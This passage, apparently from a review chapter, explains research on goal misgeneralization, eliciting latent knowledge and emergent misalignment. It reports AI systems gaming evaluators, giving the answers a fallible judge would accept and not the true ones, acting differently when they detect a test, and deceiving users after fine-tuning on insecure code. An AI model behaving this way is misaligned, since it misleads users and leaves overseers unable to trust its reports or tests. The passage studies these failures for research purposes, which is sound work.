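Consistency requires the model's answers to match but doesn't determine which answer is right. A model that confirms whatever the user suggests can be consistent. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses fragile behaviours and strengthens stable ones, such as sycophancy. As evidence, they report that answers from a small and a large model diverged about ten times as much in the reward-hacking task as in the sycophancy task. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different versions of a prompt.

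Even the improvements may have little to do with consistency. In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Exploitation of scoring flaws still fell in 70% of runs and broad misbehaviour in 80%, while sycophancy hardly changed.

Earlier studies found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the starting models. The earlier studies used ordinary models, which mostly gave sound answers to plain prompts. Their own models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic. Even among their own models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the versions already tuned to follow instructions.

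Consistency training therefore seems to spread whatever value produced the target answers. Suppose the housing association's assistant ranks calm reports by danger but lets frantic callers jump the queue. Using its rankings of the calm versions as targets can teach the assistant to rank frantic reports by danger too, while using its rankings of the frantic versions can make the queue-jumping permanent. A developer who chooses the calm versions has already decided that tone should not affect the ranking.

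## Game agents that learn the wrong goal

Human judges can be biased or inconsistent, and they can disagree, so it is often unclear whether a model learned the wrong value from good data or the right value from bad data. Video games avoid this difficulty because a program gives the reward, which can be correct every time. Agents trained on correct rewards can still learn the wrong goal if more than one goal would earn the same rewards in the training levels.

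### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles and moving enemies. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of them and has to learn general skills rather than memorize one route.

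In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

Counting coins understates the problem, because an agent that runs right hits many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

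Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of the training levels prevented most of the failures, and larger shares helped further. The coin may not need to appear in every part of a level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. A similar maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. Their agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

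"Go right" and "reach the wall" were both wrong goals that fitted the CoinRun training levels, where the coin always lay next to the wall at the end. The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the team added or removed a coin. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value reaching the wall, though both had trained on the same correct rewards.

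### Keys and chests

A goal such as "go right" is called a proxy because it stands in for the intended goal during training. In CoinRun, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly until the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game in which the match was imperfect. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

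Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent encountered them more often than rewards. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Learning a proxy instead of the intended goal requires training levels varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not later. These conditions are common, but whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias.

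An agent that competently pursues a proxy differs from one that breaks down in a new situation. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues used an agent's path through a small grid to calculate the probability that it was heading for some square rather than following a fixed rule without any goal. The probability was 99.99% when an agent went to the place where its goal had been during training, and 7% when an agent got stuck because its starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

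### Correct feedback that leaves the goal open

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the feedback rewards something the designers did not want. Suppose a programmer mistakenly rewards a CoinRun agent for reaching the end wall. The agent will run past a moved coin, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did, but for a different reason. Langosco and colleagues point out that one can tell the two cases apart by the reward the agent earns in the new situation. The agent with the faulty reward function still scores highly by that function, while the agent that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards scores badly by those rewards.

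The distinction also affects the remedy. A faulty reward function needs correcting, because training on more levels with the same reward function would only reinforce the wrong behaviour. When the rewards are correct but fit several goals, training on more varied levels can help.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes accompanied it and always took the correct order, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. The reward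 had never depended directly on following the partner, although part of the training involved predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

Another example comes from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which learned a task from only ten examples in its prompt. Each example showed the model evaluating an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, by asking the user for their values and then giving the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but the ten examples also fitted the rule "always ask at least one question first". A single example with no unknowns would have ruled out that rule.

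It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred in a model trained on human preferences. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained on comparisons, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the request. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault.

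Researchers deliberately produced the failure in most of these early examples, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how often it happens. The agent that followed its partner is an exception because its developers had built it for another purpose.

### How a wrong goal can pass training

A few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues mentioned at the start addresses how many such distinguishing examples are enough in games, where each example is a whole level. They call a level non-distinguishing if every agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also does as well as possible on the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose more than some amount *C* of the intended reward. Moving the reward isn't always enough to create a distinguishing level. If walls surround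 the cheese in a maze, no agent can reach it, so training on that level doesn't favor either goal.

An agent with the wrong goal can pass training if α, the share of distinguishing levels, is no larger than the tolerance ε. Under the full theorem, if a larger share β of the later levels is distinguishing, an agent that passed training can pursue the proxy perfectly there and fall short of the best possible average by more than β × *C*.

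Suppose the coin is moved away from the end in 2% of training levels and 90% of later levels, and training may stop when an agent's average score is within 0.03 of the best average. Suppose also that one agent always gets the coin, while another always runs right and gets it only when it is at the end.

| Agent | Average in training | Average in later use | Average if the coin has moved in every level |
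|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs right | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent that runs right is only 0.02 below the best average in training, so it passes. In later use it is 0.90 below.

The calculation also shows that a share above ε is not necessarily safe. Training performance depends on α multiplied by the average loss per distinguishing level. If the agent that runs right gets the moved coin by accident 55.5% of the time, as the crude program did, it loses only 0.445 per such level. It would pass until moved coins made up about 6.7% of the training levels, more than twice the tolerance of 3%.

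One of Shah and colleagues' games shows how training can include the evidence an agent needs, but too little of it. The agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, where monsters were nearly always around, so ignoring shields was rarely the better choice. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in an unfamiliar situation. It kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

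Longer training can help by bringing the agent closer to the best possible average, which means a smaller ε. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually learned the right goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement.

### Minimax expected regret

Another approach is to change which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret in a level is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the agent with the smallest expected regret under the worst possible mix of levels, as if an adversary had examined each agent and picked the levels where its regret is highest.

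The adversary would pick only levels with a moved coin against the agent that runs right, giving it a regret of 1, as in the last column of the table. The agent that gets the coin has no regret in any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training must finish within 0.03 of that minimum, the agent that runs right fails. Any agent that passes has an average regret of at most 0.03 under every mix of levels, including the mix it meets in later use, so the share α no longer matters.

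This is the paper's second theorem. It mainly assumes that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels, though nobody has to know in advance which levels those are, and that the reward is correct in them. The first assumption often holds in games, because a simulator can generate almost any layout. The second is harder to meet when people judge the behaviour, since an evaluator may reward a convincing falsehood as readily as an honest answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related general result, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

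The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose some levels have a coin behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one door. No agent can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5 in these levels. An agent then gains nothing under the minimax objective by reducing its regret below 0.5 in other levels, even where the coin is visible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method in two of their games, having the adversary pick the levels with the lowest reward, and it failed badly. In the game with cheese in a corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary picked in most runs were mazes in which no agent could reach the cheese, and the agents did not learn to play even ordinary levels well. Using regret avoids this problem because the best possible reward in an unsolvable maze is zero, so every agent has zero regret there.

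### How many distinguishing levels the mazes needed

The team tested these ideas in three maze games, two with cheese as the reward and one with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, needed the following share to avoid goal misgeneralization.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Wrong goal | Share needed |
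|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

These thresholds also depend on how the input is encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, the team had given the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage it to learn the wrong goal. When the network received one copy of each, ordinary training became fairly robust even with very small shares of distinguishing levels. More copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail. The choice of levels and rewards was the same in each case, so the difference came from an inductive bias the team had built into the input.

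The regret-based methods store levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on those. The simpler method can only replay levels it has already drawn from the training mix. The more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese or altered the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only from ones it already had.

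In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best results came from ACCEL when the team calculated the highest possible reward in each level exactly. This combination was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

### Where the regret-based methods failed

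The highest possible reward can rarely be calculated exactly outside small games. The practical alternative was to subtract the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest it had ever achieved there. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

An agent with the wrong goal may never get close to the best possible result on a level, so its estimated regret can be too low. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent spends so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. The adversary therefore discards the level, even though training on it would have corrected the goal.

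Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, identify the same weakness. They propose an estimate based on the agent's own predictions, which is high when a run turns out worse than the agent expected at its most promising point. The estimate improved performance in their experiments, which included mazes that sometimes required a key. Because it can mistake an impossible level for a difficult one, they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. They did not test for goal misgeneralization, where this rule could be a problem. An agent that always ignored the intended goal in some level would never solve it, so the method might exclude that level too.

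The methods in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments also failed when distinguishing levels were absent or too rare to enter the store. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere when it changed a level succeeded even when the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels, because it created them. The reward program could already score these new levels.

Good average results could also hide specific failures. The team tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents did poorly with certain positions although they coped with others. An adversary that searched perfectly would have found these weaknesses and trained the agents on them.

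### Asking which goal was intended

If no reward is available in situations that distinguish the candidate goals, a developer can still try to list those goals and ask someone to choose. Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, did this for CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each.

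| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that pursues the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent that pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The human's choice supplied one bit of information that the original levels could not. But the agent also trained further on levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward function, and still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The approach works only if the algorithm includes the intended goal among its candidates, which was easier in a game with two obvious possibilities than it would be for a value such as honesty.

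Shah and colleagues discuss the related idea of keeping many models that fit the training data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. Such a system may defer too often, because some models that fit the data will disagree about almost any new situation.

### What decides when the levels don't

Sometimes the training levels don't determine what an agent should do in a new situation, and the right choice isn't obvious to the developer either. In another maze from Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized more by colour than by shape.

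Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. A rule such as "agents prefer colour" is therefore unlikely to hold across games.

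The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted choices from the differences between scores, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Training had not required this consistency, because no agent in this group had ever had to choose between two objects.

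Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the target's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all features start at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
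|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 2 more, split equally between red and diamond. The agent ends up valuing crosses more than diamonds, although it trained on diamonds last. The model predicts that, given a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent would choose the cross in about 73% of the cases where it reached either one.

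The real agents showed the same pattern. Features that appeared in both stages gained value, and they limited how much the new features gained. A version of the model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. The evidence comes from one type of network in small mazes, with a single run for each training sequence. The order of the stages mattered less than the example might suggest, since a model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

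## Honest answers or answers the evaluator would accept

In the maze games, a program could score every level correctly. Developers who train a model to answer questions rarely have such a program, so they rely on a person or another model, whose judgment has limits. Suppose a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code works. The developers use only code that the engineer can judge reliably, so every label is correct. Two values fit every label: "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say". Users most need the truth when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and in those cases the two values lead to different answers.

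Friedl, Ward and colleagues use this example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to prove when training can and cannot guarantee honest answers. The problem dates from 2021.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. The system then carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good as one that protects the diamond. But to forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, so it has information that the people watching lack. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge.

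A natural remedy is to train an additional part, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal representation of the situation. People can label simple cases, in which a weak system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Training on these labels might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Both answer the simple cases correctly, but only the direct translator reports tampering that would fool a person.

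If the people ever mislabel a case, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. Otherwise, the two reporters have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. But they wanted a method that succeeds even in the worst case, and they argue that none of the richer datasets or training penalties they considered is sufficient.

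### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the model believes is most probable given what it has observed. They represent these beliefs as a causal model of the world and make no claim about whether the AI has a mind.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats their call, the decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but wrongly believes they took bribes and overrules a correct call. This decision is also honest but not truthful, though the error comes from a false belief rather than a lack of information.

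Friedl and colleagues prove that if a model's observations settle the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always right, so its honest answers and its true answers are the same. This is encouraging, because developers usually can't observe a model's beliefs but can sometimes check its answers. If such a model is rewarded for true answers, it does best by giving its best guess, just as a referee would if an infallible video review checked every decision.

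Real evaluators are fallible, so Friedl and colleagues also define an evaluation simulator, a model that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. This definition extends the idea of a human simulator to any evaluator, including another AI system.

### Mistakes that the model can predict

An evaluator's mistakes do the most damage when the model can predict them. Suppose the model recognizes a timing bug, which makes code fail only when two operations happen in the wrong order. The table shows, with invented numbers, how likely each answer is to match the engineer's label.

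| The engineer's mistakes | "Broken" matches the label | "Works" matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels a random 10% of all code | 90% | 10% |
| Overlooks 40% of timing bugs | 60% | 40% |
| Overlooks 90% of timing bugs | 10% | 90% |

In the first two rows, the honest answer earns more reward on average. In the last row, the model earns more by calling the code sound even though its evidence indicates otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, given what the model can observe, the most likely label differs from the most likely truth for at least one training question.

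Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every training condition. The proof first shows that matching the evaluator earns the most reward, so an optimal agent gives the evaluator's answer even when that answer is probably wrong. It then shows that an agent can be optimal under a wide enough range of conditions only if it has learned how its world works, so it knows when that answer is probably wrong. This second step relies on an earlier theorem, which covers almost all tasks in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the score.

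Sycophancy may be a familiar example, because a misconception that the judges share with the user is often visible in the prompt.

The theorem applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. If timing bugs occur in 0.1% of the training code and the engineer overlooks 90% of them, an honest model's average score is only 0.0008 below the maximum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could still produce an honest model, just as it could leave a game agent with the wrong goal.

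### Flawless feedback

Removing all mistakes from the labels makes honesty optimal, but dishonesty remains optimal too. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues define goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment, meaning the world in which the agent acts, is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training condition. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for one does very badly on the other.

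Lemma 1 assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, training may then produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. The ambiguity makes this agent optimal in training too, so training may produce it, but it does very badly by the training goal in the new situations. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example.

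Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to question answering, where one goal is to give the answer most likely to be true and the other is to match the evaluator. The same answers are best for both goals if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but the goals diverge under any other condition where the evaluator would make mistakes. Training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, which pursues the second goal, even when every label is correct.

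Better evaluators reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the developers plant bugs that the engineer would miss and label that code "broken", a model can no longer match the labels by saying what the engineer would say. But it could learn to say what the engineer would say if given the list of planted bugs, and it would then still approve code with a bug that nobody had planted or noticed. The planted bugs may also help by making the evaluator more complicated to simulate, since the model would have to keep track of which bugs the developers know about, while telling the truth is no more complicated than before.

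### Is training indifferent?

The word "may" in Theorem 5.2 depends on the premise that training is indifferent between equally capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Training that continues until an agent reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between an agent that reaches that level and one that doesn't. But an honest agent and an evaluation simulator are equally capable in training, so a capability threshold doesn't separate them.

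The premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the definition depends on what the developers know. If they know nothing that excludes the simulator, they can't be certain of avoiding it. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that an evaluation simulator will emerge. It would hold whether one emerged from half of all training runs or from one in a billion.

In practice, training has an inductive bias that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, as the game with the cheese and the dish showed. For code, the bias could favor either honest answers or answers an engineer would accept. A model that writes good code has probably already learned to recognize bugs, and reporting them seems simpler than also working out which ones an engineer would notice. But pretraining trains the model to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes, so it has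 had a lot of practice at simulating human judgment.

Even if honesty is the simpler solution, a model that predicts the evaluator's answers can fit the labels better when they contain learnable mistakes. In the free energy formula from singular learning theory, fit matters more relative to simplicity as the dataset grows, so collecting more labels of the same quality eventually favors this evaluation simulator.

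The proofs cannot show which way the bias goes in actual language models. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on how honest behaviour generalizes from easy questions to hard ones.

### Feedback on a model's internals

The impossibility result covers training that depends only on the model's behaviour. If developers could read a model's beliefs, they could reward it for reporting them. The training environment would then distinguish an honest model from an evaluation simulator even on easy code, because the honest model bases its answer on the code, while the simulator bases its answer on the engineer's likely opinion.

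*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, should be a central aim of AI development because it could make systems easier to audit. It also lists obstacles, including the difficulty of scaling up the methods and mismatches between a network's representations and human concepts. In a simple example from Christiano and colleagues, a predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of a diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Translating between the two is easy here, but it may not be when the concepts differ more. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables.

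A tool meant to separate a model's beliefs from the answers an evaluator would accept can also confuse the two. If developers calibrate the tool on code that the engineer labelled, it may pick out the model's representation of the engineer's opinion, because that opinion matches the truth on every labelled example. Developers could check for this by telling the model that a novice will review the code, then telling it that an expert will review the same code. The tool's reading should stay the same if it tracks whether the code works, and may change if it tracks the reviewer's opinion.

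The theorem as stated therefore does not apply to internal feedback. Whether such feedback would produce honest models is a separate question, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work.

### What tests of behaviour can settle

Developers can also test a trained model and try to infer what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much can be inferred from such tests. They assume at first that the system maximizes a known outcome and has correctly learned the effects of its actions in the original setting. The effects it expects in a new setting remain unknown.

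In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The system will now treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure.

| Treatment | Patients with good blood pressure who recover | Patients with good blood pressure who don't | Patients never seen with good blood pressure | Possible recovery rate with the second drug |
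|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20–80% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40–100% |

The ranges overlap, so the system might expect either treatment to be better, and its past behaviour can't show which. Better coverage can settle the question. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and B cured all of them but A only half, the ranges would be 90–100% for B and 45–55% for A. An observer could then be sure that the system would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact, meaning that whenever the ranges overlap, the system's behaviour is consistent with beliefs that favour A and with beliefs that favour B. Observing the system in several settings can narrow the ranges. But if the system learns only that something has changed, not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice.

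The uncertainty grows if the system pursues a proxy for recovery, as an evaluation simulator pursues a proxy for truth. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, we can't infer anything from the system's behaviour about its choices in the new setting. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, we can still infer something. In the original example, B's recovery rate could be at most 40 points below A's. Here, B's score on the proxy could be up to 64 points below A's.

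Some beliefs that matter for values can't be inferred from behaviour, even in familiar settings. Bellot and colleagues consider one notion of fairness, in which a decision is fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with the system believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer could never conclude that it intends to be unfair.

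A model may also behave differently because it detects signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where different values produce the same test results. One example is a grid in which agents must cross lava by a bridge. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails, but in later use it has them only half the time. Three agents could pass every test:

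- One avoids the lava with or without guardrails.
- Another needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them.
- A third takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

Santos-Grueiro proves that no test can distinguish models that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the assumption that such models are among the candidates. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, and notes that inductive bias could constrain behaviour outside the tests. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It behaved differently on prompts that had the same meaning but lacked those signs. Because the fine-tuning was deliberate, the result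 doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

The same paper gives a more practical result, a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. The limit depends on how much the model's observations reveal about which one it is in. If they let it guess correctly only 60% of the time, the probability of any action can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. Realistic tests therefore help against a model that behaves well only when tested.

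They help less with the code checker. An evaluation simulator can behave the same way in tests and in real use, and testers who miss the same bugs as the engineer will mark its answers correct. A test can rule out a particular alternative to honesty only if the testers know the right answer in a case where the two differ.

### Infinitely many functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan published a much more sweeping argument in 2024, which he explains in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American. He argues that people can put a language model in an unlimited number of situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions. Researchers can observe only a tiny share of those situations, whether they study the model's answers or its internal workings. For any well-behaved function, infinitely many others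 match everything observed so far and differ from it later. In one of Arvan's examples, the model tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. Arvan concludes that no research can establish in advance whether a model will misbehave, and that alignment is not a feasible goal.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument in its review of 94 alignment papers, including the claim that a model is always far more likely to diverge from an apparently aligned function than to keep to it.

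The main objection is that the same reasoning would rule out all learning from experience. A model that has told the truth since January 1, 2026 has not followed that function, but it may be following one with a date in 2027. Similarly, all past observations of bread fit both "bread is nourishing" and "bread is nourishing until 2027". The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this puzzle about induction in general, and people still rely on bread and bridges. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through policing, military force and social incentives. But any confidence that these will work tomorrow also rests on a finite number of past observations.

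The argument's weak point is its step from the number of functions to their probability. Infinitely many starting dates for lying can't all be equally probable, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or more than 1. Suppose we give a probability of 1/2 to a model that always tells the truth, 1/4 to one that starts lying in its first year, 1/8 to one that starts in its second, and so on. After three truthful years, the probability that the model will always tell the truth has risen to 8/9, although infinitely many later starting dates remain possible. Other starting probabilities would give other answers, so we can't infer how likely a model is to stay truthful from the number of functions without some account of which ones training favors.

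Training favors some of the functions that fit its data over others. For example, assistants fine-tuned almost entirely on English instructions also follow instructions in other languages, although infinitely many functions fit the English examples and fail in French.

The evaluation simulator is a more plausible alternative to honesty than a lie with a fixed starting date. Nothing in training favors one date over another, but "say what the engineer would say" describes exactly how the labels arose. A rule such as "tell the truth until lying is safe" falls between the two. It is less arbitrary than a date, but a model would gain from following it only if training had already given it a goal that lying would serve.

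## How far a behaviour learned from narrow examples spreads

An honest model and an evaluation simulator differ only on questions that the evaluator gets wrong, but models that learn the same narrow task can differ far more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved GPT model on code with security flaws, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

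### The insecure-code experiment

In each training example, a user asks for help with some code, and the assistant supplies code with a flaw it doesn't mention. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example where the code should accept only web addresses that belong to the user's company. The assistant's check allows any character where the address should have a dot, so an attacker could register a similar address that passes.

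Owain Evans, one of the experiment's authors, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that the fine-tuned models deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. One model put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

The amount of misbehaviour varies with the model, the dataset and the test. Li and colleagues gave about 2,000 everyday prompts to four open models fine-tuned on the insecure code. Another model scored the answers from 0 for benign to 100 for clearly evil, and the average score was 27.7. On the eight open-ended questions from the original experiment, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time.

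### The same code under a different request

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user wanted insecure code for teaching, and models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching purpose, so they had learned the task without the wider misbehaviour.

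The table compares four values a model might learn from the two versions.

| Candidate value | Fits code with a hidden flaw | Fits flawed code for a class | Likely dinner guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | Yes | Yes | An ordinary list |
| Harm the user | Yes | Poorly | An ordinary list |
| Act as a bad character | Yes | Poorly | Nazi leaders |
| Give users what they ask for | No | Yes | An ordinary list |

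The original data fits all of the first three values and can't separate them, because every example is a coding request. The model's behaviour outside coding is more informative. For example, inviting Nazis to an imaginary dinner harms no user, so it suggests a bad character. In the teaching version, the model can produce the same code by giving users what they ask for, as it already did before fine-tuning. Someone who checked only the answers in the two datasets would miss this difference.

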